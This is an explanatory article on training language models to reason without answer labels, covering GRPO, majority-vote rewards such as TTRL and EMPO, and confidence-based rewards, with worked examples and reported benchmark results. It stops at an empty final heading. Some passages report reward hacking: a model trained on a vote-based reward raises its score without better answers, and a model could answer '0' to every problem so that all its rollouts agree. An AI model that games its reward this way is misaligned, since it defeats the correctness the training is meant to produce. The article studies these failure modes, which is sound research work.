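# Intrinsic Rewards as Proxies for Correctness in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning

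## What is reinforcement learning without labels?

Reinforcement learning without labels trains a language model to reason by having it work on problems without being given the correct answers. The model produces many attempts at each problem, and a program scores each attempt using only the model's own outputs. The score might depend on whether the attempt reaches the same answer as most of the others, or on how much probability the model assigned to the words in it. Training then makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

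Such a score stands in for correctness, but agreement and confidence go with correct answers only some of the time. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) write in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that training on these rewards often recovers most of the improvement that an answer key would have brought, and in some settings all of it, but can also raise a model's accuracy and then ruin it. Reinforcement learning without labels changes one part of an established procedure that uses them.

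### Tokens, rollouts and checked answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a prompt $x$ and the tokens produced so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Researchers write this as $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi$ is the model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning), $\theta$ its parameters, $y_t$ the next token and $y_{<t}$ the response tokens before it. A program draws one token from this distribution, appends it and repeats until the response ends. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a response with probability 0.36. Reasoning responses can run to thousands of tokens, which makes this product extremely small, so most formulas add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

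The program draws tokens at random, so the same prompt yields different responses. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. At a temperature of 1, the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, while lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. A rollout is one complete response that the model samples for a prompt during training. For a mathematics problem, it usually consists of reasoning (the "chain of thought") and a final answer in a fixed format that a program can extract.

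In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Until then, developers had mostly scored responses with a reward model, a second network that imitates human judgments. *Tulu 3* replaced it with a verification function. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, applied this method at large scale. For about 26,000 mathematics questions, a program compared the model's answer with a reference answer and gave a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For competition programming problems, it ran the model's code against test cases. DeepSeek did not grade the reasoning that led to the answer. During training, one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved its accuracy on a hard American high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 77.9%.

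### How a reward becomes an update

Most studies of label-free training use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it by sampling a group of rollouts for the same prompt and comparing each with the rest. If the group has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

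$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $\sigma_r$ is their standard deviation. Every token in the rollout receives this same number. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. Two brakes usually keep the model from moving too far: the algorithm clips large changes, and a penalty (the "KL term") grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. Some experiments, including those of Wilson and colleagues, drop the penalty.

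If three of eight rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the other five earn 0, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(3 × 5)/8, about 0.484. Each rewarded rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ 1.29, and each of the other five has (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one rollout were rewarded, its advantage would be about 2.65 and the other seven would have about −0.38 each, so a success gets a larger advantage when it is rarer.

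If all eight rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, whether the rollouts are all right or all wrong. (The denominator is zero too, so implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that with 0/1 rewards, the update from one prompt points from the average unrewarded rollout towards the average rewarded one, and the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies its length. That multiplier is 0.5 when half the rollouts are rewarded, 0.484 for three in eight, 0.331 for one in eight and 0 when all the rewards are equal.

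Unanimous groups are common. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, a group of eight is unanimous with probability $p^8 + (1-p)^8$. This is under 1% for a problem it solves half the time and 66% for one it solves one time in twenty. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick put the overall share of unanimous groups at 44%.

GRPO computes advantages from the rewards of eight rollouts, whether or not those rewards measure correctness, so a trainer can replace the answer key with another source of rewards without changing the rest of the algorithm. The replacement does change which prompts produce no update. If all eight rollouts are wrong, an answer key gives them equal rewards and the model doesn't update. But if five of them share the same wrong answer, a reward for agreeing with the majority gives those five a higher advantage than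 the other three, and the update makes that wrong answer more likely.

### Why labels run short

The most obvious reason to train without labels is their cost. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that automatic scoring does not remove this cost, because each new problem still needs its own reference answer or test suite, and these are expensive to write in expert fields. The problems also have to get harder as the models improve.

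Many domains also lack a simple way to check answers. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training questions because their correctness is difficult to determine. Creative writing and open-ended questions can have several good answers, and the quality of each depends on context. Even in programming, where a computer can run the code, someone has to supply the tests. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) is motivated by the limits that missing or costly labels place on RLVR.

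The third reason concerns more capable models. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that reliable labels become increasingly infeasible as models reach or pass human expertise in specialised fields, because the people who would write the labels can no longer be sure of them. The experiments bear on this reason only indirectly. He, Zuo and colleagues, like Wilson and colleagues, train on problems with known answers, hide the answers from the label-free runs and use them to monitor those runs. Known answers are the only way to find out whether a reward tracks correctness, but relying on them limits the evidence to problems people can already solve.

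### Intrinsic rewards and their neighbours

An intrinsic reward is a training reward computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities, with no answer key or outside checker. One family measures agreement among rollouts. Its simplest member, the majority-vote reward, gives 1 to rollouts with the most frequent answer in their group. The other family measures confidence from the token probabilities. The word "intrinsic" can mislead because in classic reinforcement learning, as Yang and colleagues note, it refers to rewards for curiosity, which push a system towards unfamiliar states. Confidence rewards instead favour outputs that already have high probability under the model.

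External checks also avoid human labels for each problem, but they take their evidence from outside the model. Many tasks are much harder to do than to verify. Finding the integral of a function can be difficult, for example, while testing a proposed integral takes only a numerical calculation at a few points. Likewise, a computer can run a program, and a proof checker such as Lean can test every step of a proof once a person or model has formalized it. He and colleagues use the term "unsupervised RLVR" for both intrinsic and external rewards, and they expect external rewards to scale better because a compiler's checks do not become less reliable as the model improves. However, a test suite may be incomplete, and a proof checker cannot verify that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. Using a tool also does not necessarily make a reward external. Some systems let the model call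 a Python interpreter while it reasons and then compare its final answer with an answer key, which is ordinary RLVR.

Some methods that need labels are easy to confuse with confidence rewards because they also use the model's probabilities. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, sample a chain of thought $z$ for a prompt $p$ and compute $\log \pi_\theta(a^* \mid p, z)$, the log-probability that the model assigns to the reference answer $a^*$ after that reasoning. The reward is higher when the reasoning makes the reference answer more probable. The method needs no checker, so it also applies to long answers that no program could match exactly. It matched or beat 0/1 rewards on mathematics problems with short answers, but only matched ordinary supervised training on long answers. Someone still has to provide $a^*$ as a label,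 whereas a confidence reward uses the probability of the model's own output, whether or not that output is correct.

### Earlier work

These ideas predate reasoning models. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimisation for classifiers with few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. It penalises uncertain predictions on the unlabelled examples during training, on the assumption that the boundary between two classes should run through regions where data are sparse. Pseudo-labelling, which Lee described in 2013, takes a classifier's most confident guess for an unlabelled example and trains on it as if it were the true class, although nobody has checked it. Self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced for language models, samples several chains of thought for one question and takes a majority vote by returning the most frequent final answer. It improved accuracy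 without changing the model's parameters. In 2025, agreement rewards used this kind of vote as a training signal.

### Models, benchmarks and scores

Results in this field depend heavily on the model that training starts from. A base model has learned only to predict the next token in a large body of text. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further on examples of requests and good responses, often followed by reinforcement learning. A distilled model is a smaller model trained on the outputs of a stronger one, such as the several small models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its large one. Model names usually include the type. Qwen3-1.7B-Base is a base model from Alibaba's Qwen series with 1.7 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is an instruction-tuned model from Meta with 8 billion. Both are small by current standards, and much of the evidence on intrinsic rewards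 comes from models of about this size.

Four benchmarks recur. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The AMC and the harder AIME are American high-school contests, and researchers use problems from particular years, such as AMC 2023 or AIME 2024. LiveCodeBench is a collection of dated programming problems, so testers can choose ones published after a model's training data ended, and it scores solutions by running them. Some of these tests are now too easy for the strongest models (DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% on MATH-500 in January 2025), but they still distinguish between small models. A year of AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three percentage points, and a score based on one attempt at each would be very noisy.

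Researchers therefore sample $k$ responses per problem and summarise them in one of three ways. The mean accuracy is avg@k; He and colleagues report avg@32 on AIME and AMC. The chance that at least one of the $k$ responses is correct is pass@k, and the accuracy of the most frequent answer is maj@k. These names vary between papers. *DeepSeek-R1*, for example, calls avg@k "pass@1" and maj@k "cons", for consensus.

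Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and eight responses give 12 three times, 10 four times and 7 once. Then avg@8 is 37.5%, pass@8 is 100% and maj@8 is 0%, because 10 is the most frequent answer. If training makes a model give its most frequent answer to each problem more often, avg@k rises on every problem where that answer was already correct, while maj@k may not change. A higher avg@k alone therefore does not show that the model can solve problems where its most frequent answer was previously wrong.

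## How does agreement among a model's answers become a reward?

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, built a training method on the majority-vote reward. They called this method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on the same questions that it will face in the test, without seeing their answers. For each question $x$, the method runs through these steps:

1. The model samples $N$ rollouts.
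2. A program extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each rollout.
3. The most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-label, $\hat{y} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]$.
4. Rollout $i$ earns a reward of 1 if $a_i = \hat{y}$, and 0 otherwise.
5. GRPO converts the rewards into advantages and updates the model.
6. When the question comes up again, the updated model samples new rollouts and the program takes a new vote.

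Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* that earlier researchers also trained models on majority answers, but usually for only one or a few rounds. If the labels stay fixed, a model can do little more than learn to reproduce the old majority answers. In TTRL the labels change as the model changes, so they can get better or worse.

### One question, eight rollouts

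One example is the question "How many diagonals does a regular octagon have?" Each of the eight corners has diagonals to five others, and this counts every diagonal twice, so the answer is 8 × 5 / 2 = 20. Including the sides by mistake gives 28, and forgetting to halve gives 40. The table shows two possible groups of eight rollouts, with the advantages GRPO would compute from the vote and from an answer key.

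| Group | Answer | Rollouts | Reward from the vote | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | 20 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| | 28 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| | 40 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.29 |
| Wrong majority | 28 | 5 | 1 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| | 20 | 2 | 0 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| | 40 | 1 | 0 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

When the majority is correct, the vote and the answer key produce exactly the same update. When it is wrong, the vote lowers the probability of the two correct rollouts, which an answer key would have raised strongly. Only the rollout that answered 40 earns the reward it deserves. (Zuo and colleagues find that such deserved zeros are common on hard problems, where wrong answers scatter, and they credit them with part of TTRL's success.)

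The update makes the model more likely to answer 28, so 28 is more likely to win the next vote. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows from round to round. A correct majority grows in the same way. The rewards are five ones and three zeros in both cases, so they don't show whether the majority is correct.

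### Results of TTRL

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each benchmark. They took the vote over 64 rollouts per question (32 on MATH-500), then trained on 16 of those to save computation. They went through each set of questions 40 to 60 times and used no KL penalty. The table gives the percentage accuracy with greedy decoding before and after training. The two Qwen2.5-Math models are base models specialised in mathematics.

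| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.0 → 20.0 | 32.5 → 53.0 | 33.0 → 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.7 → 43.3 | 38.6 → 67.5 | 50.6 → 84.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.3 → 3.3 | 19.3 → 32.5 | 47.8 → 61.8 |

On AIME, the 7B Qwen model went from 5 correct answers out of 30 to 13. The team's code page, PRIME-RL's *TTRL* (2025), lists three more runs, which ended at 13, 13 and 14, so the improvement was not due to a lucky run. The other two models did not improve on AIME, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to limited capacity.

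The TTRL paper also compares these scores with those of models that other teams trained on labelled data, but acknowledges that the comparison looks unfair because those models had not trained on the test questions. A better control was Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the same MATH-500 questions with the true answers, and TTRL's accuracy curve came close to that model's. A model trained with TTRL on one benchmark also improved on the others.

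Zuo and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each MATH-500 difficulty level separately. Accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest problems (level 1) and from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. They conclude that TTRL depends on what the model already knows. But before training, the model did worse on level 1 than on level 3, where it scored 36.3%, and its level 1 responses shrank during training from an average of 2,339 tokens to 624. Both facts suggest that many of the early failures had little to do with the mathematics.

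Other researchers have reproduced the gains. In *TTVS*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on eight models from the Qwen3, Qwen2.5 and Llama families. TTRL was the baseline they were trying to beat with their own method, so they had no reason to exaggerate its gains. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose for all eight models, by between 5.4 points (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) and 22.3 points (Qwen3-4B).

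After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a higher avg@64 than the untrained model's maj@64 on every benchmark, and in one experiment the final avg@16 beat the initial maj@16 by more than 20 points. If the model had only learned to give its original majority answer every time, its accuracy would have matched that of the original vote. The trained model must be getting some questions right, at least some of the time, on which the first vote was wrong. Zuo and colleagues point to the repeated voting, since a better model produces better votes and so better labels. That explains how gains can build on each other, but not why training on a wrong vote should ever lead to a right one.

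### Variations on the vote

Shafayat and colleagues developed self-rewarded training (SRT) at the same time as TTRL, with the same reward:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{answer}(y) = y_{\text{majority}}]$$

The main difference is that SRT trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one set of problems and tests it on others, so its scores measure how well the training carries over to new questions. It also uses all 32 rollouts per question for both the vote and the update, and it replaces GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. A rollout has no vote if the program can't extract an answer from it, and the program drops the question if none of the 32 has an extractable answer. If the program instead treated all failures as the same blank answer, it could reward the model for not answering.

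At its peak, SRT roughly doubled the base model's accuracy on held-out AIME and AMC problems. It matched training with true answers on two of the three training sets. On the third, a set of 17,398 contest problems called DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final performance of training with true answers before its accuracy collapsed.

A 0/1 reward ignores how the losing votes fell. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, give graded credit instead. Their method, EMPO, sorts the $G$ rollouts for a question into clusters with equivalent answers and rewards each rollout with its cluster's share of the group:

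$$r_i = \frac{|c(i)|}{G}$$

where $c(i)$ is the cluster that contains rollout $i$. In the octagon group with the wrong majority, the rewards are 5/8 for 28, 2/8 for 20 and 1/8 for 40, which GRPO turns into advantages of about +0.76, −1.07 and −1.68. The wrong majority still wins, but the correct answer now loses less ground than the rarer mistake.

EMPO also skips questions on which the rollouts agree too much or too little. It measures agreement with semantic entropy, $H = -\sum_c p(c) \log p(c)$, where $p(c)$ is the share of rollouts in cluster $c$. With natural logarithms, $H$ is 0 for a unanimous group of eight, about 0.90 for the octagon groups and 2.08 when all eight answers differ. Very high entropy means the model is close to guessing, and training on groups with very low entropy risks making it overconfident.

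Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 20,000 mathematics questions without answers raised its average over five benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO with an answer key. Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on questions from other subjects. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many fields, rose from 32.1% to 50.1%, compared with 54.5% when trained with an answer key. However, putting five worked examples in the untrained model's prompt raised its score to 46.8%, so most of that gain did not require training.

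TTRL, SRT and EMPO look only at final answers. CoVo, from Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, also uses the reasoning that led to them. It divides each rollout into $T$ intermediate states, one at the start of each reasoning step, and measures how probable the model finds each candidate answer from each state. The candidates are all the different final answers in the group. The distance from state $s_i$ to answer $y$ is the average negative log-probability of the answer's tokens:

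$$d(s_i, y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{j} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid s_i, y_{<j})$$

Consistency (Con) is the share of states whose nearest answer is the rollout's final answer. Volatility (Vol) is the position of the last state with a different nearest answer, divided by the number of states $T$. Suppose a rollout has five states, numbered 0 to 4, whose nearest answers are 28, 28, 20, 20 and 20, and its final answer is 20. Its consistency is 3/5 and its volatility is 1/5. If the nearest answers are instead 20, 28, 20, 20 and 28, and the final answer is 28, consistency is 2/5 and volatility is 3/5. On problems from two benchmarks, correct rollouts tended to settle on their final answer earlier than incorrect ones and to stay with it.

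CoVo then treats each rollout as an arrow of length Con at an angle of Vol. All $m$ rollouts with the same answer receive the length of their average arrow:

$$r_{\text{int}} = \frac{1}{m} \left\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{m} \text{Con}_i \, (\cos \text{Vol}_i, \sin \text{Vol}_i) \right\rVert$$

Because this is an average, an answer with two steady rollouts can receive a higher reward than one with five erratic rollouts, so CoVo can favour a minority answer. Turning all the arrows by the same angle does not change the length of their average, so volatility affects the reward only where it differs between rollouts with the same answer. CoVo also adds a "curiosity" bonus for reasoning steps to which the model assigns low probability, because there would be nothing to compare if all the rollouts looked alike.

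CoVo raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 47.0% to 51.2%, compared with 51.8% for GRPO with an answer key. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 68.2% with CoVo, which was higher than with GRPO and 2.8 points above its score before this training, measured with worked examples in the prompt. These gains are much smaller than TTRL's, but both models were already instruction-tuned, and neither was trained on the test questions.

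Self-play systems such as R-Zero apply the majority vote to problems that a copy of the model writes. According to He and colleagues, R-Zero rewards the problem-writer most when the solver is about 50% confident, which keeps the problems from becoming too easy or too hard.

### When agreement points to the right answer

All of these rewards rest on the assumption that a model's independent samples agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones. This is plausible because valid methods lead to the same answer, while different mistakes often lead to different answers. CoVo also relies on agreement within each rollout.

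Let $p(a)$ be the probability that a single rollout ends in answer $a$. As the number of rollouts grows, the majority vote settles on the answer with the largest $p(a)$. The pseudo-label is then correct exactly when the right answer is more probable than any single wrong one, even if most rollouts are wrong. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, the vote will be reliable when no wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time, but it will usually be wrong when one wrong answer comes up 40% of the time.

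More rollouts make the vote more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. Suppose only two answers occur and the model gives the right one 60% of the time. A vote among 9 rollouts is right 73% of the time, and a vote among 65 about 95% of the time. If the model gives the right answer only 40% of the time, the figures fall to 27% and 5%. The Marquis de Condorcet proved the general result for juries in 1785. His jurors could correct one another because they erred independently. Rollouts are also independent draws, but they come from a single model and share its misconceptions, so adding more reduces only random sampling error.

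Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, divide the error of the vote into chance variation from using a finite number of rollouts and bias in the "population majority", the answer that would win with unlimited rollouts. They conclude that this bias is generally impossible to detect without outside supervision, so their method addresses only the chance variation.

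How often the majority is wrong depends on how hard the problems are for the model. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, report that correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that a majority can reflect a systematic bias, as in the octagon example, where several rollouts omit the same step.

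Majority voting can also reward an arbitrary answer when agreement is weak. If eight rollouts give eight different answers, the published pseudo-code for TTRL picks the first as the winner. Only that rollout gets a reward of 1, so it receives the largest advantage possible in a group of eight. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns more generally that voting can amplify noise when consensus is weak, and proposes labeling an answer as correct only if it meets a strict standard of agreement. EMPO avoids this problem even without its entropy limits, because eight clusters of one have equal rewards and produce no update.

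Training can also undermine the assumption. Agreement is evidence of correctness as long as only the problem makes the rollouts agree, but these methods reward agreement itself. CoVo's developers note that a model could exploit a majority-vote reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, because all its rollouts would agree and each would earn the full reward.

### Why the answers must be short and comparable

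Voting requires a program that can decide whether two answers are the same. This is fairly easy in mathematics, where simple rules can match 1/2 with 0.5. But two correct proofs or essays will almost never match word for word, so every rollout would form its own cluster. He and colleagues describe the lack of suitable extractors and comparison rules as a limit on all agreement rewards.

Outside mathematics, EMPO depends heavily on how well answers are compared. Zhang, Wu and colleagues first used DeBERTa, a language model with 300 million parameters, to determine whether two answers meant the same thing. It clustered answers poorly, and training led to frequent reward hacking, in which the model being trained raises its reward without improving its answers. Switching to a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained to compare answers solved the problem. This model doesn't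 check whether an answer is correct, but it was trained on supervised examples, so the method is no longer fully unsupervised. The choice of training questions also favoured the method, because Zhang and colleagues removed any with a reference answer of more than 128 characters and any that contained the word "prove" or "proof".

Short answers carry their own risk when there are only a few to choose from, because wrong rollouts are more likely to agree. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong rollouts agree, so the vote is reliable only if the model is right more than half the time. With four options, wrong rollouts can split among only three answers. TTRL nevertheless raised the scores of all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. Three models started below 17%, although random guessing would score 25%, and two of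 those were still below 25% after training. Models that score so far below chance probably often fail to give a usable answer, and some of their improvement may come from learning to give one.

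## How does a model's confidence become a reward?

Voting works only if a program can extract the final answers and tell which ones match. A confidence reward uses only token probabilities, so the same formula can score a number, a proof or a piece of code. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind these rewards in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*: a reasonably capable model is more likely to be right when it is confident.

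### Five measures of confidence

Let $p_t(v) = \pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ be the probability the model assigns to token $v$ at position $t$. Let $V$ be the vocabulary, $|V|$ its size and $|y|$ the number of tokens in the response.

Self-certainty is the reward in Intuitor, a method from Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. It measures how far each next-token distribution is from the uniform distribution $U$, which gives every token the probability $1/|V|$. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

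$$r_{\text{SC}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t), \qquad \text{KL}(U \,\|\, p_t) = -\log |V| - \frac{1}{|V|} \sum_{v \in V} \log p_t(v)$$

Self-certainty is 0 when the model assigns every token the same probability. It has no upper limit, because the logarithm of a probability falls without bound as the probability approaches zero.

The second measure is entropy, which EMPO applies to clusters of answers. Here it applies to the possible next tokens: $H(p_t) = -\sum_v p_t(v) \log p_t(v)$. Its maximum is $\log |V|$, for a uniform distribution. Since low entropy means high confidence, the reward is its negative. A method called RENT averages it over the response:

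$$r_{\text{ent}}(y) = -\frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H(p_t)$$

EM-RL, the method of Agarwal and colleagues, adds up the entropies without dividing by the length. (Signs are easy to get wrong here. An appendix by Zhao and colleagues prints the entropy reward with the opposite sign, which would reward uncertainty.)

Entropy also measures distance from the uniform distribution, because $\log |V| - H(p_t) = \text{KL}(p_t \,\|\, U)$. Self-certainty swaps the two distributions, which changes how much each token counts. Entropy weights the logarithm of each token's probability by that probability, so very unlikely tokens hardly matter. Self-certainty weights all tokens equally. Qwen2.5 has a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so its most likely next token supplies one term in 150,000. Nearly all the others reflect how little probability the model gives to tokens that it would almost never choose.

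The third measure looks only at the tokens that the program actually drew. It is their mean log-probability:

$$r_{\text{log}}(y) = \frac{1}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_t(y_t)$$

He et al. call this "trajectory-level entropy", a confusing name because the formula contains no entropy. The name comes from the total log-probability of a response, or trajectory. The average of this total over many sampled responses equals minus the entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. A second version of EM-RL uses the total as its reward.

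RLSC uses the probability of the whole sequence, $\prod_t p_t(y_t)$, as the reward. Its logarithm is the total log-probability, so the two rewards rank rollouts in the same order, but their sizes are very different. If one rollout has a log-probability of −100 and another −110, the first is about 22,000 times as probable. With the product as the reward, a single rollout can therefore receive nearly all the reward in its group.

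RLSF measures the gap between the two most probable tokens, and only within the final answer $a$, after the model has finished its chain of thought $c$:

$$r_{\text{gap}}(y) = \frac{1}{|a|} \sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \left[ p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)} \right]$$

Here $p_t^{(1)}$ and $p_t^{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities at position $t$ of the answer, given $x$, $c$ and the answer tokens so far.

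Self-certainty and entropy use the whole distribution at each position, while the gap uses only two of its probabilities. The value of all three at a given position is the same whichever token the program draws next. Mean log-probability and sequence probability use only the probability of the drawn token, which makes them noisier.

### Where the measures disagree

Suppose the vocabulary has four tokens. Distribution A gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01. Distribution B gives one token 0.90 and each of the others about 0.033. The table uses natural logarithms.

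| Measure | A | B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 1.27 | 1.19 | A |
| Entropy | 0.79 | 0.43 | B |
| Gap between the top two | 0 | 0.87 | B |
| Log-probability of the sampled token | −0.71 or −4.61 | −0.11 or −3.40 | Depends on the draw |

For A, the self-certainty is $-\log 4 - (2 \log 0.49 + 2 \log 0.01)/4 = -1.39 + 2.66 = 1.27$. Most of the 2.66 comes from the two tokens with a probability of 0.01, which is lower than the probability B gives any token. Entropy gives those two tokens little weight and mainly reflects the even split between A's other two. A model that split its probability evenly between 20 and 28 on the octagon question, and gave every other answer almost none, could therefore have high self-certainty even though its top-two gap would be zero.

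The log-probability of the sampled token averages −0.79 for A and −0.43 for B, the negatives of their entropies. But one in ten tokens sampled from B gets a reward of −3.40, much lower than A usually gets.

Intuitor puts self-certainty scores into GRPO's advantage formula in place of the 0/1 rewards. Two long rollouts almost never have the same self-certainty, so even a group whose answers are all right, or all wrong, produces an update. GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores that differ by hundredths can produce advantages as large as scores that differ by whole units. Training therefore favours some rollouts over others even when the model is about equally confident in all of them.

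### Results on mathematics and code

Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, the dataset that MATH-500 also comes from. They compared self-certainty as a reward with an answer key and, for the 3B model, with a majority vote. The table shows percentage accuracy with greedy decoding. In CRUXEval-O, the model predicts what a short Python function will return.

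| Model | Training reward | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| | Answer key | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| | Majority vote | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| | Self-certainty | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 63.6 | 2.6 | 17.8 |
| | Answer key | 75.0 | 20.0 | 53.8 |
| | Self-certainty | 75.0 | 19.0 | 57.4 |

On mathematics, training on self-certainty nearly matched training on the answer key with the 3B model and equalled it with the 7B model. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on the code scores, because the training problems contained no programming. They suggest that rewarding the whole response teaches habits that carry over better than those learned from rewarding the final answer. The 3B model's results fit this idea, but on LiveCodeBench the advantage over the answer key disappeared at 7B and was small or absent for Qwen2.5-14B,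 Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B.

Some of the improvement on code came from learning to give an answer at all. Before training, the 7B model scored lower on LiveCodeBench than the 3B model, which is unlikely to reflect its programming ability. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, the 3B model, while training on MATH, returned only the placeholder comment from the prompt's code template up to step 20. It wrote an incorrect program at step 30 and a correct one at step 40. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B started at 0% on LiveCodeBench because it produced repetitive nonsense, and reached 9.9% after training.

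Agarwal and colleagues used more data and trained separate models for mathematics and code, so their code results do not measure transfer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 35,000 mathematics questions and Eurus-2-7B-SFT, a model already fine-tuned on worked solutions, on 25,000 programming questions. Each question had four rollouts. These are the average scores over five mathematics benchmarks and two coding benchmarks:

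| Training reward | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| Answer key or tests, GRPO | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| Answer key or tests, RLOO | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| Share of the vote | 40.7 | – |
| Negative entropy | 42.9 | 27.0 |
| Total log-probability | 41.6 | 26.4 |

The dash is there because there is no simple way to take a vote among programs. Both confidence rewards fell between GRPO and RLOO on code, and the differences on mathematics were small. However, all the reinforcement learning runs were stopped early using a validation set, which normally needs its own labels. Early stopping matters a great deal if a reward can ruin a model when training continues. Zhao and colleagues also cite RENT as evidence that a negative-entropy reward can improve reasoning without labels.

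### Reward or loss?

A confidence score, unlike a vote or an answer key, is a smooth function of the model's parameters, so a trainer can skip reinforcement learning and adjust the parameters directly to raise the score. This direct method holds a sampled text fixed and makes the model more confident about the next token at each position. Reinforcement learning makes whole rollouts more likely when the model is confident in them, so it can also steer the model towards lines of reasoning in which it will be more confident later on.

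Agarwal and colleagues tried direct entropy minimisation with one sampled response per question. It raised the mathematics average to 40.2%, nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, with about a thirteenth of the computation. It barely helped on code (22.8%). *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports substantial gains from a single unlabelled example and about ten training steps, which can hardly have taught the model new mathematics. The paper uses a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on decontaminated data to rule out the possibility that the model had already seen the test problems.

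When Zhao and colleagues applied the direct method to self-certainty, accuracy rose at first and then collapsed, whereas their comparison run, which used reinforcement learning with the same score, remained stable. They credit this stability to GRPO, which uses self-certainty only to compare rollouts with one another. It may also matter that self-certainty has no upper limit. A model can raise it indefinitely by pushing the probabilities of unlikely tokens closer to zero, while entropy can't fall below zero.

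### Does confidence track correctness?

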